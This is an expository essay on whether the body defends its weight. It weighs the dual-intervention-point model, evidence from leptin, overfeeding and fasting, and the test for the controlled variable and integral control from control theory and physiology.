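The *dual-intervention-point model* treats body weight like the last room. Speakman and colleagues trace it to work by Herman and Polivy in 1984, and later by Levitsky and by Speakman. In this model, the body actively resists further loss below a lower intervention point and further gain above an upper one. Between the two points, food, habits and surroundings largely determine weight. Müller and colleagues summarize the model as two set points with a settling point between them.

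Ordinary thermostats also tolerate small deviations, because otherwise a system that both heats and cools would keep switching between the two. Speakman and colleagues say their model differs because it has no target inside the range and separate pressures set the two boundaries. The gap between the boundaries can therefore be wide and can vary greatly from person to person.

The evolutionary argument is that starvation set the lower boundary and predators set the upper one, since a fat animal is easier to catch. About two million years ago, human ancestors had tools, weapons, fire and social groups, and predators became much less dangerous to them. Mutations that raised the upper boundary then no longer led to deaths, so they accumulated at random. Speakman calls this the "drifty gene" hypothesis. Nearly everyone stays thin where food is scarce, but where it is plentiful, weight rises until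 each person reaches their own upper boundary, which for some people is in the obese range.

This explains why people in the same surroundings differ so much, and why weight differences are partly genetic. It also means we don't have to assume that the regulator is faulty. According to Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues, a person 1.75 m tall could gain about 30 kg, going from a BMI of 20 to 30, without any active resistance from the body.

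Higginson and colleagues dispute the evolutionary argument. The animal in their simulations does best with a single threshold, because extra fat changes the risks of starvation and predation at every weight, including the middle of the range. Two thresholds are better only if switching between activities is dangerous, for example because the animal has to cross open ground to reach its food. Even then, the animal is not indifferent to its weight between the thresholds. It keeps gaining weight until it reaches the upper one and then keeps losing weight until it reaches the lower one, so two animals of equal weight may be heading in opposite directions. Safer surroundings also raise both thresholds, so if our ancestors' escape from predators explains obesity, the thinnest people should have become heavier too.

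A supporter of the zone could reply that it need not be ideal. *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* suggests that moderate differences in weight may have had little effect on survival and reproduction. The simulations partly support this, since storing too much fat does far less harm in them than storing too little. But the same result is also a reason to expect a single target that is defended more strongly against loss than against gain.

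### Why is it hard to lose 5%?

The main objection to the model is that many people with obesity struggle to lose even 5% of their weight, although they are far above any plausible lower boundary. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues place that boundary near a BMI of 20. The body should not resist such a loss inside a zone of indifference. Yet some trials have found increased hunger after dieting, and energy expenditure can fall by more than the lost tissue explains.

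Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues reply that some of the hunger may come from knowing that one is on a diet. Not every trial found this hunger, and people who ate freely for two weeks from a diet low in ultra-processed food lost about 2% of their weight with no apparent change in appetite. This supports their view modestly, because a 2% loss is a small push and the diet itself may have been more filling. The response to SGLT2 inhibitors is harder to explain this way, because patients seem to compensate for a loss of calories they cannot feel, and most people with type 2 diabetes have a BMI well above 20.

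The model may offer a better explanation. If rich surroundings have pushed heavy people's weight up to its upper boundary, their bodies are already suppressing their appetite, and losing even a little weight would weaken that suppression.

For example, when the stove in the two-boundary room is turned up to 30 units, the room rests at 21.9 degrees while the air conditioner removes 8.1 units. If a hidden unit removes another 5 units, the room cools by only half a degree, because the air conditioner removes 4.5 fewer. So the room resists cooling even though it is more than 6 degrees warmer than the level at which its heater comes on. Once the hidden unit removes 9 units, the air conditioner is off, and any further push cools the room as much as it would cool the stove room.

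On this reading, a heavy person would get hungrier after losing the first few kilograms, but further loss would not increase hunger until they neared the lower boundary. With a single set point, hunger should keep rising with each kilogram lost until it saturates. The difficulty of losing the first 5% fits both models, but comparing hunger after small and large hidden energy losses in the same people could help separate them.

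### A hormone that matters most when it falls

Much of the case for lopsided regulation rests on leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. People who lose weight have less leptin, burn less energy and feel hungrier. Rosenbaum, Goldsmith and colleagues (2005), in *Low-dose leptin reverses skeletal muscle, autonomic, and neuroendocrine adaptations*, studied people who were maintaining a reduced weight. Their muscles had become more efficient, and their sympathetic nervous system activity and thyroid hormone levels had fallen. Small doses of leptin reversed these changes.

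Adding leptin at a person's usual weight does much less. *Effects of chronic leptin infusion on subsequent body weight and composition* describes potent effects in people and rodents that lack leptin, but little or no effect on eating and energy expenditure in those at their usual weight or above. In one human trial that Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues cite, injections raised leptin to 19 times the level in the placebo group, but weight loss was moderate at best and varied greatly.

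Supporters of a set point can describe this as leptin resistance, meaning that the body still reacts when leptin falls but has become insensitive to a rise. Speakman considers this explanation contrived. In the dual-intervention-point model, leptin acts mainly at the lower boundary, and some other signal acts at the upper one.

Either way, the evidence concerns one signal, and a fuel gauge that reads "full" whenever the tank is more than half full would give a similar pattern. A driver could use it to decide when to refuel but not when to stop filling, but might still stop on seeing petrol run down the side of the car. Similarly, the body could respond weakly to added leptin and still defend strongly against weight gain through another signal.

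### What happens after overfeeding?

Animals do defend strongly against weight gain. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes two rhesus monkeys that responded to prolonged overfeeding by eating nothing for up to 35 days. Two animals are a small sample, but the obese mice in the tube-feeding experiment described earlier also stopped eating. Leptin seems to contribute to this response. Rats with defective leptin receptors resumed overeating within a day after overfeeding ended, whereas normal rodents ate little for several days. The rats with defective receptors still ate very slightly less than usual, though, which suggests that another signal was also involved.

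*Metabolic response to experimental overfeeding in lean and overweight healthy volunteers* (Diaz, Prentice and colleagues, 1992) reports the most closely monitored experiment in people. For six weeks, seven lean and three overweight men received 50% more energy than they needed. One man began working as a hospital porter and took up daily running and cycling. He gained only 1.3 kg, while the others gained an average of 7.6 kg. The men could then eat as they liked for another six weeks, though one left before the end.

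Eight of the men, including the one who left early, lost an average of 4.2 kg in this period. That was 55% of what they had gained, and individual losses ranged from 42% to 86%. Diaz and colleagues left out the porter and a man whose son had died. At the leak rates used earlier, a body that responded only passively would have lost 8 to 15% of the gain. Losing 4.2 kg in six weeks takes an average deficit of roughly 680 kcal a day. The men's energy expenditure returned to about its original level, so most of the deficit probably came from eating less, though nobody recorded what they ate.

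The men did not see their weights during this period, but several had needed new trousers and must have known they were heavier. Relief at the end of forced eating could also explain some of the early loss. But some men had thought themselves too thin and were pleased with the gain, and they still lost weight.

The loss had almost stopped by the fifth week, with more than 3 kg of the gain remaining. Diaz and colleagues concluded that the body senses its weight but corrects it imprecisely. An upper boundary would also produce a partial return, because the body would stop actively resisting once its weight was back inside the zone. The men then began a restricted diet for the next phase of the study, so we don't know whether they would have lost the rest without it.

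A longer experiment suggests that they might have. Twelve pairs of identical twins gained about 8 kg on a total surplus of 84,000 kcal, and had lost about 7 kg four months after the overfeeding ended. A passive body would have lost only 20 to 37% of the gain by then. Twins in the same pair also tended to recover similarly, which points to a genetic influence.

The size of the push also seems to matter. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* cites a study in which three days of overfeeding did not reduce later eating, and another in which 21 days reduced it markedly. People in the US and other rich countries tend to gain about half a kilogram over the winter holidays and do not fully lose it before the next ones. Either a zone of indifference or a single set point with a slow sensor would explain why people correct large gains and keep small ones. Also, if appetite responds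 to weight gain as strongly as it is estimated to respond to weight loss, a gain of half a kilogram would reduce appetite by perhaps 50 kcal a day, which would be hard to notice among the other things that affect eating.

### Energy expenditure may lean the other way

In 1995, Rudolph Leibel, Michael Rosenbaum and Jules Hirsch published a study of how energy expenditure responds to weight gain and loss. According to Rockefeller University's *Rockefeller Researchers Find Evidence That Weight Change in Humans Affects Metabolism*, they used a liquid diet to hold 41 volunteers at a new weight after a gain or loss of at least 10%. Eighteen of the volunteers were obese and 23 had never been obese.

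After losing 10% or more of their weight, the never-obese volunteers burned 6 kcal less per kilogram of lean tissue each day than at their usual weight. After gaining 10%, they burned 9 kcal more. For someone with 55 kg of lean tissue, that is about 330 kcal a day less after the loss and 500 kcal more after the gain. In the obese volunteers, the fall and the rise were both 8 kcal per kilogram. The adjustment was still there after up to 16 weeks at the new weight.

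If anything, expenditure in the never-obese group responded more strongly to weight gain than to weight loss, the opposite of what the leptin evidence suggests. But Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues point out that nobody formally compared the two directions. The response to weight gain had a standard deviation of 7 kcal, and gaining a kilogram involves a different amount of energy than losing one.

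Diaz and colleagues disagree with Leibel's team about whether there is an active rise in energy expenditure. The men they overfed also became about 10% heavier, and burned about 1.8 megajoules (430 kcal) a day more in a sealed chamber that measured their energy use. Diaz and colleagues could explain the whole increase by the men's larger bodies and the work of digesting more food. For example, stepping on and off a block took 11.4% more energy, close to the 10.4% rise in weight. Recalculated per kilogram of lean tissue, the increase is roughly 3 to 5 kcal, about half the rise in the 1995 study.

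The weight-loss results of the 1995 study are harder for the dual-intervention-point model to explain. The obese volunteers were far above any lower boundary, yet their energy expenditure fell at least as much as it did in the never-obese volunteers. The model could explain this if the obese volunteers had been burning extra energy at an upper boundary and stopped as they lost weight, but the experiment did not test for that.

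### A lopsided lake

Even a clear asymmetry would not prove that a system has two boundaries, or that it regulates anything. Suppose a lake's outlet carries away one unit of water a day for each metre of depth. The lake also has a dam 10 metres high, and another 9 units a day spill over it for each metre the water rises above the top. If rain brings 10 units a day, the lake stays level with the top of the dam. Five more units a day raise it by only half a metre, while five fewer lower it by 5 metres.

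This lake strongly resists rising and hardly resists falling, so measurements of its depth alone show the same pattern as a room at its upper boundary. But all the compensation is passive, because no part of the lake changes its effort. The spill depends entirely on the depth of the water and the shape of the dam.

The same energy deficit can also take more weight off a thin person than off a heavy one, even if neither adjusts how much they eat or burn. Thin people lose more muscle and other lean tissue for each kilogram of fat they lose, and lean tissue contains much less energy per kilogram than fat.

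Limits on how far a response can go can also make a symmetric regulator look asymmetric. An overfed mouse cannot cut its food intake below zero, and a heater cannot cool a room. To find out whether the regulation itself is asymmetric, researchers would have to measure food intake and energy expenditure at several weights above and below the usual one, then compare how steeply each changes with weight on the two sides, where neither has reached its limit.

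### Fasting and overfeeding in thin and heavy people

Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues propose comparing people with obesity to healthy people who are naturally very light, often despite wanting to gain weight. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* defines this condition, *constitutional thinness*, as a BMI of 17.5 or less. Constitutionally thin people should be near their lower boundary, and people with obesity should be far above theirs. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues want human volunteers because, according to Speakman, the boundaries moved apart during human evolution, so animals may not have the same gap.

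In the fasting experiment, both groups would go without food for a day or two and then eat freely. If the body defends a single set point, the groups should compensate about equally. If it defends two boundaries, the thin group should compensate sooner or more strongly, by eating more, burning less energy or both.

A fair comparison is hard to arrange. If the thin volunteers burn 1,800 kcal a day and the heavy ones 3,000, a 36-hour fast leaves the thin group short of 2,700 kcal and the heavy group short of 4,500. To give both groups the same deficit, the researchers would have to feed the heavy group again after less than 22 hours, and the shorter fast could itself change the response.

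If the body regulates fat, which is uncertain, equal deficits are not equal pushes either. A deficit of 2,700 kcal met entirely from fat would use up about 0.3 kg, which is 4% of the fat in a person with 7 kg but less than 1% in a person with 40 kg. A stronger response in the thin group might then reflect a larger relative push rather than a nearby boundary. During a 22-hour fast, leptin falls by a larger percentage in lean people than in people with obesity. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues count this in favour of two boundaries, but the same doubt applies. Fasting also raises ketones and free fatty acids more in people of normal weight. Both tend to suppress appetite, so these changes work against compensation.

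The food offered after a fast can hide the fast's effect on how much people eat. In a 2024 study, volunteers either fasted for a day or ate enough to meet their needs, then ate freely for a day from vending machines stocked with 40 foods. The volunteers ate as much after the normal day as after the fast. The tempting food had apparently raised intake so much that hunger could not raise it further, so Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues recommend bland food. They also warn that short experiments can miss slow responses. Hunger can rise within a day or two, but some changes in hormones and energy expenditure appear only after weeks or months. If the body regulates fat, the deficit may have to last for weeks to provoke a response.

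In the overfeeding experiment, researchers would fix how much the volunteers ate, so only changes in energy expenditure or in losses through stool and urine could limit weight gain during that phase. Changes in appetite would show up afterwards, when the volunteers chose their own food again. The prediction from a single set point is unclear, because leptin resistance might weaken the response in people with obesity, or prolonged overfeeding might overcome it.

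What the two-boundary model predicts depends on how plentiful food is where the volunteers live. Where food is scarce, nobody should be near their upper boundary or resist. Where it is moderately plentiful, only people with a low upper boundary should resist. Where it is very plentiful, everyone should be close to their own upper boundary and resist about equally.

Most results show little difference in how much weight thin and heavy people gain when overfed. In the experiment by Diaz and colleagues, the lean men gained 7.7 kg and the overweight men 7.5 kg. *Deliberate overfeeding in women and men* (1986) found that neither initial weight nor body fat explained why some people gained more than others. But in a 1950s study from Edinburgh, lean people gained less than people with obesity on a similar surplus.

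Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues suggest that Edinburgh in the 1950s may have been a moderately rich environment, and Britain and the United States in the 1980s and 1990s very rich ones. They admit this is speculative. Unless researchers can measure how rich an environment is before they see who gains weight, the two-boundary model can fit either result.

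## Which variable is being defended?

Comparing thin and heavy people after a fast assumes that the body regulates weight or fat, but nobody knows which quantity it senses. A working regulator can look broken if we measure the wrong quantity. Suppose a house has its thermostat in the hall. When someone lights a fire there, the boiler cuts back and the bedroom gets cold. Someone measuring only the bedroom temperature would see it fall along with the heating, and might conclude that nothing regulates the house's temperature.

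A regulator can respond only to what it senses. It varies its effort to keep the sensed quantity steady, which makes other things that the effort affects vary. *Living Control Systems*, a paper on honeybee behaviour, gives the knee jerk as an example. The doctor's hammer stretches the thigh muscle, and the muscle contracts to resist the stretch, producing the easily seen kick as a side effect.

### Guess, disturb, compare

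Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, describes a method for finding the variable that a system defends, the *test for the controlled variable*. It comes from perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to keep their perceptions at preferred levels. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, sets out the steps:

1. Guess which variable the system defends, preferably as a formula.
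2. Apply a disturbance that should move this variable.
3. Calculate how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the disturbance.
4. Measure how far it actually moves.
5. If it moves about as far as calculated, try another guess. If it moves much less, try other disturbances, and refine the guess until the opposition is as complete as possible.

Research on how people and dogs catch flying objects shows how a guess about the defended variable can fail. One theory was that a fielder runs so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line. Shaffer and colleagues tested this with dogs chasing Frisbees, whose irregular flight would bend the line unless the dog's running kept it straight. They rejected the theory because the line bent.

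Two other candidates were the speed and the acceleration of the object's image. It is hard to disturb one without the other, so Marken and colleagues simulated pursuers that controlled one or the other and compared them with real pursuers chasing toy helicopters. The simulation that controlled speed accounted for 93% of the variation in the real pursuers' movements, and the one that controlled acceleration accounted for 75%. Marken considers speed more likely but wants tests with other disturbances.

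### Measuring stability

Powers measures how well a system stabilizes a candidate variable by comparing two variances:

*S* = 1 − √(*E*/*O*)

*O* is the variance the observer measures. *E* is the variance expected if the disturbances and the system's effort both affected the candidate variable but were unrelated to each other. An *S* of zero means no control, a negative *S* means the effort stabilizes the variable, and a positive *S* means the effort makes it less stable.

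Suppose the boiler in the house heats the hall and the bedroom equally, both rooms have a leak rate of 1, and no heat passes between them. Sun and draughts affect each room independently. With constant heating, they would make each room's temperature vary slowly with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The thermostat in the hall has a gain of 9, so it cancels 90% of each change there and reduces the hall's standard deviation to 0.3 degrees. To do this, it has to vary the heat with a standard deviation of 2.7, and the bedroom receives the same varying heat.

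| Candidate variable | Expected variance *E* | Observed variance *O* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall temperature | 16.3 | 0.09 | −12.5 |
| Average of the two rooms | 11.8 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| Bedroom temperature | 16.3 | 16.3 | 0 |

The thermostat makes the bedroom's temperature less steady than constant heating would, with a variance of 16.3 instead of 9. The average temperature of the two rooms looks weakly regulated only because it includes the hall.

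The expected variance must also allow for passive compensation. A ball in a bowl moves around less than a ball on a table, so anyone who ignored the bowl when calculating *E* would wrongly conclude that the ball was defending its position.

### What people do with a cursor

Powers tested the method by asking each person to choose one of four cursors on a screen and hold it steady. A single handle moved all four cursors, two in one direction and two in the other, and each cursor had its own random disturbance. *S* was typically between −4 and −9 for the controlled cursor. For the others, it ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs and was close to zero in ten-minute runs.

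Powers then asked people to keep some other aspect of the display constant. Many eventually found they could, for example by keeping two cursors level with each other. The difference between the cursors' positions passed the test, but an observer who tested each position separately could have missed the control because both cursors wandered up and down together.

In Marken's online demonstration *Nature of Control* (2014), the user moves a mouse to keep a single cursor under a target while the computer disturbs the cursor. For a skilled user, the correlation between the cursor and the hand is usually between −0.2 and 0.2. The correlation between the hand and the disturbance is stronger than −0.99, even though the user cannot see the disturbance.

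The correlation is strong because the cursor's position is the sum of the hand's effect and the disturbance, so the hand can keep the cursor still only by cancelling the disturbance. If the hand's effect and the disturbance have equal variance, a correlation of −0.99 between them gives an *S* of −9.

The weak correlation depends on the kind of regulator. In the thermostat room, the heat is always nine times the shortfall, so an accurate thermometer would show a perfect correlation between temperature and heat. In Powers's data, people seem to use something closer to integral control, in which the cursor's offset from the target determines the hand's speed and direction, not its position. If the hand's position varies around a steady average, it has no long-run correlation with that speed and direction, because the hand moves away from the average as much as it moves back. The hand's position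 is therefore almost uncorrelated with the cursor's, even though the cursor is all the person can see.

Powers points out that a researcher using a standard experiment would wrongly rule out the cursor as a cause of the hand movements. For the same reason, a weak correlation between body fat and how much people eat would not rule out fat as an influence on eating.

*Nature of Control* measures stability more simply, as the variation expected if the person did nothing, divided by the observed variation. A value of 1 means no control. Like *S*, this works even if the observer doesn't know the value the person is aiming for. Someone who deliberately holds the cursor an inch to the right of the target has a large average error but high stability.

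### A disc that only seemed controlled

In another demonstration, Marken's *Just Following Instructions* (2017), the user tries to keep a coloured disc about a quarter of an inch wide while the computer disturbs its size. Six grey discs surround the coloured one. While the grey discs stay the same size, users control the coloured disc well, and an observer would conclude that they are defending its size.

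The grey discs then start to grow and shrink. In Marken's example, control of the coloured disc was nearly three times more accurate before this change than after it. The changing background might have distracted the user, but the coloured disc also grew and shrank with the grey discs, which distraction would not explain. Marken concludes that the user was controlling the disc's size relative to its surroundings. While the surroundings stayed constant, no disturbance of the coloured disc could have shown whether the user was controlling its actual size or its relative size.

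Watching more carefully is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed about 100 people a video of two people with pens in opposite loops of a knotted rubber band. One was trying to keep the knot over a dot while the other pulled it away. None of the viewers worked out what the first person was trying to do. They typically answered that this person was copying the other or drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In a later experiment, 5 of 40 viewers told to watch the knot gave the right answer, compared with 4 of 39 told to watch the pen.

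A computer program that knows the disturbances can identify the controlled variable better than people can by eye. In Marken's *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, one mouse moves three cartoon characters, each with its own disturbance, and the user steers one of them on purpose. The program identifies that character by finding the one whose movements correlate least with its disturbance. When Marken asked six people to identify it by eye, four did no better than chance, and the other two were right about 65% of the time.

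### Giving the sensor a false reading

A variable that passes the test might still be a side effect of something else the system defends. Powers therefore also checks whether the system senses the variable. Covering the controlled cursor with cardboard ended control, while covering the other cursors made no difference.

A related experiment changes the sensor's signal without directly changing the variable. Suppose the thermostat room is at 18 degrees with its dial at 20 and the outdoor temperature at 0. A candle placed under the thermostat makes it read two degrees too high. It now reads 20, so the heater switches off. The room cools and settles at 16.2 degrees, where the thermostat reads 18.2. The reading is now only 0.2 degrees above where it started, but the room is 1.8 degrees colder.

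Physiologists have done this with body temperature by warming a small part of an animal's hypothalamus. The animal begins to shed heat, for example by panting, although the rest of its body is no warmer than before, and its body temperature falls. Cooling the same region makes the animal produce or conserve heat. (With a trained AI agent, an experimenter can change what the agent observes.)

For body fat, leptin is the obvious signal to change. The rodent experiments described earlier included both stimulating and blocking it. Testing both directions helps because illness caused by a drug could explain why an animal eats less, but not why it eats more when the signal is blocked.

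These results show that leptin can influence eating, but not that the body defends a particular amount of fat. The candle affects the heater just as turning the dial down by two degrees would, so a response to a false signal looks the same as a change of target. Leptin is also an imperfect measure of fat. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues report that it fell by 80% in people of normal weight who fasted for 72 hours, though such a fast might use up 0.8 kg of fat, or about 5% of the fat in someone who has 15 kg. In another experiment, two days of diets that made people store or release fat did not change their leptin.

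A failure to respond is also hard to interpret, because people who barely react to extra leptin might still respond to a fall in leptin, or their bodies might sense fat in another way.

### What might the body be weighing?

Fat is the most familiar candidate for the variable behind stable body weight. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues list several others:

- **Lean mass.** The body may try to preserve or rebuild muscle and organs, with fat accumulating as a by-product. After weight loss, hunger should then persist until lean tissue has recovered, even if fat has already returned.
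- **Glycogen.** This is the carbohydrate stored in the liver and muscles. In mice, a lower carbohydrate balance on one day predicted more eating the next. Two human studies found something similar, but several others did not, and nobody has identified a signal that reports glycogen to the brain.
- **Load on the legs.** The body may have a "gravitostat" that senses the weight its legs carry.
- **Glucocorticoids.** These hormones dissolve in fat, so a larger fat store might dilute them in the blood and reduce appetite. But free cortisol, the main human glucocorticoid, rises after both overfeeding and fasting, so its level alone could not tell the brain whether to increase or reduce eating.

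The choice of candidate determines how large a push has to be and how long it must last. The table estimates how long a deficit of 500 kcal a day would take to reduce each candidate by 5% in a 75 kg person with 20 kg of fat and 55 kg of lean tissue, half a kilogram of which is glycogen. The estimates assume that the person doesn't compensate and that a quarter of the weight lost is lean tissue. The glycogen estimate also assumes that glycogen supplies the whole deficit at first.

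| Candidate | Reduction of 5% | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Glycogen | 25 g | 5 hours |
| Fat | 1 kg | 19 days |
| Load on the legs | 3.75 kg | 8 weeks |
| Lean mass | 2.75 kg | 5 months |

A one-day fast can therefore be a large disturbance if the body defends glycogen but a very small one if it defends fat. If people eat no more than usual afterwards, that is little evidence about whether they defend fat. If they do eat more, they may be responding to the loss of glycogen.

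SGLT2 inhibitors disturb more than one of the variables that might be defended. Patients on canagliflozin lost about 90 g of glucose a day, which is large compared with the body's glycogen store. If patients were defending glycogen, they should start eating more within days, whereas if they were defending fat or weight, their intake should rise gradually as they lost weight. The modelling described earlier fits a slowly changing variable better, but the early loss of water makes its estimates for the first few days hard to interpret.

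Other pushes can separate candidate variables that usually change together. Liposuction removes fat but leaves most lean tissue and glycogen in place. A weighted vest increases the load on the legs without adding any tissue. If the body defends that load, a person who wears the vest for long enough should eat less or burn more energy and lose weight, which wouldn't be expected if the body defends only fat. Switching between diets with equal energy but different amounts of carbohydrate would alter glycogen more than fat, at least at first. Each push has its own side effects, such as discomfort from surgery or the vest, so agreement among several would be more convincing than any one result.

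### When several candidates seem to fit

Partial opposition can mean that we guessed the wrong variable or that the regulation is weak. In the house, the average temperature of the two rooms had an *S* of −0.8, although the thermostat sensed only the hall. If the thermostat's gain were 1 instead of 9, the hall itself would have an *S* of only −1.2. With noisy measurements, an observer could easily confuse a weakly defended variable with one that merely correlates with a strongly defended one.

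The defended variable may also be a combination of things that vary separately. Marken's example is the taste of lemonade, which depends on sugar, acid, oils and water. Someone who adds more sugar when the lemons are sourer is keeping the taste steady, but measuring sugar alone would not show this. Similarly, the body might respond to some combination of fat, lean tissue and recent eating, and testing each one separately would show only partial control.

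A system can also defend several variables at once and change the target for one to control another. Powers gives the example of a rat that presses a lever for food. If each pellet requires twice as many presses, the rat presses about twice as fast. If free pellets arrive as well, it presses less, and it stops once they arrive at the rate it had been earning. The rate of food delivery therefore passes the test. Yet underfed rats eat more than normal when food becomes available again, so the target rate is not fixed, and the rat may be changing it to restore something else, such as fat. Marken therefore warns that a variable may still be defended even if the system once fails to oppose a disturbance to it, because the target may have moved.

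The number of variables a system can defend independently depends on how many ways it can act. Powers's participants could control only one aspect of the display at a time because the handle moved only up and down. A rat with a single food can change how much it eats but not the proportion of protein, so it cannot correct its fat and its lean tissue independently by eating. Offering two foods, one rich in protein and one rich in fat, would give the rat a second way to respond. If it then restored both tissues more completely, its earlier failure would have come from having only one food, not from a lack of regulation.

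## Does a defended level need a stored target?

A system can defend a level very precisely without storing that level as a value. In the thermostat room, the target is stored as the position of a dial. Wirtshafter and Davis's model of the rat has no stored target, but the simulated rat's weight shifts whenever the food gets tastier. Some other systems without a stored target return to exactly the same level under almost any load.

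### Effort that keeps changing

Integral control closes the gap that a proportional thermostat leaves below its dial setting in cold weather. The shortfall determines how fast the heating *changes*, not how much heat there is:

d*u*/d*t* = *K*(*r* − *x*)

As before, *u* is the heating, *x* the room's temperature and *r* the dial setting. The constant *K* is the extra heat that each degree of shortfall adds per hour. The heating keeps rising while the room is too cold and keeps falling while it is too warm, so it can stop changing only when *x* equals *r*. The room still loses heat at the rate *a*(*x* − *T*), where *a* is the leak rate and *T* the outdoor temperature. The heating therefore comes to rest at

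*u* = *a*(*r* − *T*)

With the dial at 20, a leak rate of 1 and an outdoor temperature of 0, the room settles at 20 degrees and uses 20 units of heat. If the outdoor temperature falls to −10, the room returns to 20 degrees and uses 30 units. If the outdoor temperature stays at 0 but the leak rate doubles, the room again returns to 20 degrees and uses 40 units.

The room returns to exactly 20 degrees however small *K* is, but the return can be slow. If *K* is 0.1, the cold spell first cools the room to about 12 degrees, and the room takes nearly a day to get back to within one degree of 20. Someone who took measurements only on the first afternoon would conclude that the room was poorly regulated. A much larger *K* speeds up the response but makes the temperature swing above and below 20 before it settles. Engineers therefore often combine proportional and integral control. The proportional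 part limits the initial drop, and the integral part removes the remaining error.

### Taking away the dial

This controller still has a dial. Now imagine a heater with two mechanisms attached to its valve. A clockwork motor opens the valve steadily, adding *p* units of heat every hour. A second mechanism closes it faster the warmer the room is, removing *q* units an hour for each degree above zero. Together they give

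d*u*/d*t* = *p* − *qx*

The valve stops moving only when *x* = *p*/*q*, which is 20 degrees if *p* is 2 and *q* is 0.1. The formula doesn't include the leak rate or the outdoor temperature, so the room returns to 20 both in the cold spell and after losing its insulation, again using 30 units of heat in the first case and 40 in the second. The heater does this even though none of its parts is set to 20.

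The room therefore has an *implicit set point*, a level that it defends although no part stores it as a separate value. The expression *p* − *qx* equals *q*(*p*/*q* − *x*), which is the earlier equation for the room with the dial, with *K* = *q* and *r* = *p*/*q*. So if the two rooms start with the same temperature and heating, they respond identically to every open window, hidden cooling unit and change in the weather.

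Changes to *p* or *q* do move the level. If fresh oil speeds up the motor by 10%, the room settles at 22 degrees. If *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.125, it settles at 16. The level is independent of the room's surroundings only as long as they don't affect these two rates. If cold weather slowed the motor by 10%, the room would settle at 18, and an observer might mistake it for a room with a weak thermostat.

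The valve must also stay where the two mechanisms leave it. Suppose it sags enough to cut the heater's output by 1% each hour. The room then settles at 18.2 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 17.3 when it is −10. A proportional thermostat with a gain of 10 and its dial at 20 would give the same two temperatures.

Living cells face a similar problem, because they constantly break down the molecules that do the correcting. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* explains that cells can integrate an error if the rate at which they break down such a molecule does not depend on its amount. This can happen when the enzymes that break it down are working at full capacity.

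### Bacteria, calcium and blood sugar

Bacteria such as *E. coli* swim in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn them in a new direction. They tumble less when the concentration of a nutrient rises, which keeps them heading towards it. But within minutes they tumble as often as before, even if the concentration stays high, which lets them respond to the next change.

In a model by Barkai and Leibler, one enzyme makes the receptors that detect the nutrient more active by attaching methyl groups to them. Another removes methyl groups, but only from active receptors. Nutrient makes the receptors less active, so removal slows down while attachment continues. Methyl groups accumulate until the receptors are active enough for removal to match attachment again. Attachment corresponds to the clockwork motor and removal to the mechanism that closes the valve. Like the valve's position, the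 methyl groups store the correction made so far, not the target.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that this model's structure includes integral control. Earlier experiments had found that the bacteria's return stayed precise even after large changes in the amounts of the proteins involved. Yi and colleagues argue that such a robust, exact return requires some form of integral control. If they are right, an exact return under many different conditions means that something inside the system accumulates the error. But the error need not come from a comparison with a stored value.

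Blood calcium may work in a similar way. A cow that starts producing milk loses much more calcium for as long as she gives milk. A proportional response alone would leave her blood calcium permanently low. El-Samad, Goff and Khammash therefore treated calcium regulation as integral control in *Calcium homeostasis and parturient hypocalcemia* (2002). According to Quanta Magazine (2019), El-Samad and Khammash concluded that one molecule could not do this alone, and identified two well-known hormones that could do it together.

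Parathyroid hormone rises when calcium falls and releases calcium from the skeleton in proportion to the shortfall. It also makes the kidneys produce more of a second hormone, an active form of vitamin D that helps the gut absorb calcium from food. Because parathyroid hormone controls how fast the body makes active vitamin D, the amount of active vitamin D depends on the size and duration of the shortfall.

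Biologists have also built an integral controller into living cells, as Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019) report in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*. In their design, the cell makes one molecule at a constant rate and another at a rate proportional to the regulated variable. The two molecules neutralize each other, so the difference between their amounts records the accumulated error. The regulated variable settles where the two production rates are equal, so its level is again a ratio of rates.

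In the body, a whole tissue can accumulate the error. Insulin lowers blood glucose, but people's sensitivity to insulin can differ by almost a factor of ten. Healthy people's fasting glucose nevertheless stays within about 10% of 5 millimoles per litre. Karin, Swisa and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamical compensation in physiological circuits*, explain this with a model in which glucose controls the growth of beta cells, the cells in the pancreas that secrete insulin:

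d*β*/d*t* = *β* × (production rate − removal rate)

Here *β* is the working mass of these cells, and both rates depend on glucose. When glucose is above its usual level, production exceeds removal and the mass grows, and when glucose is below that level, the mass shrinks. If a person's insulin sensitivity halves, glucose rises at first, but over days to months the mass doubles and glucose returns to its old level.

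In this model, the response to a meal also returns to what it was before, a property that Karin and colleagues call *dynamical compensation*. Ordinary integral control restores only the resting level. The model predicts that the person's insulin will be twice as high throughout the day. In the measurements they cite, people with and without insulin resistance did have similar daily insulin curves once researchers scaled them by fasting insulin. But these were group averages, which can hide differences between individuals.

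The glucose level is the point where the production and removal rates cross, so changing either rate can move it. In the room with the clockwork motor, a 50% increase in *p* would raise the temperature by 50%. The beta cells seem less sensitive to such changes. In experiments on cells from mice and rats, the death rate fell steeply at around 5 millimoles per litre. Karin and colleagues calculate that with such a steep curve, a 50% change in production would move the crossing point by less than 10%.

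The mechanism can still fail if insulin sensitivity falls too quickly. Very high glucose is toxic to beta cells, so glucose may reach a level at which they die faster than the body replaces them. The loss of cells then raises glucose further.

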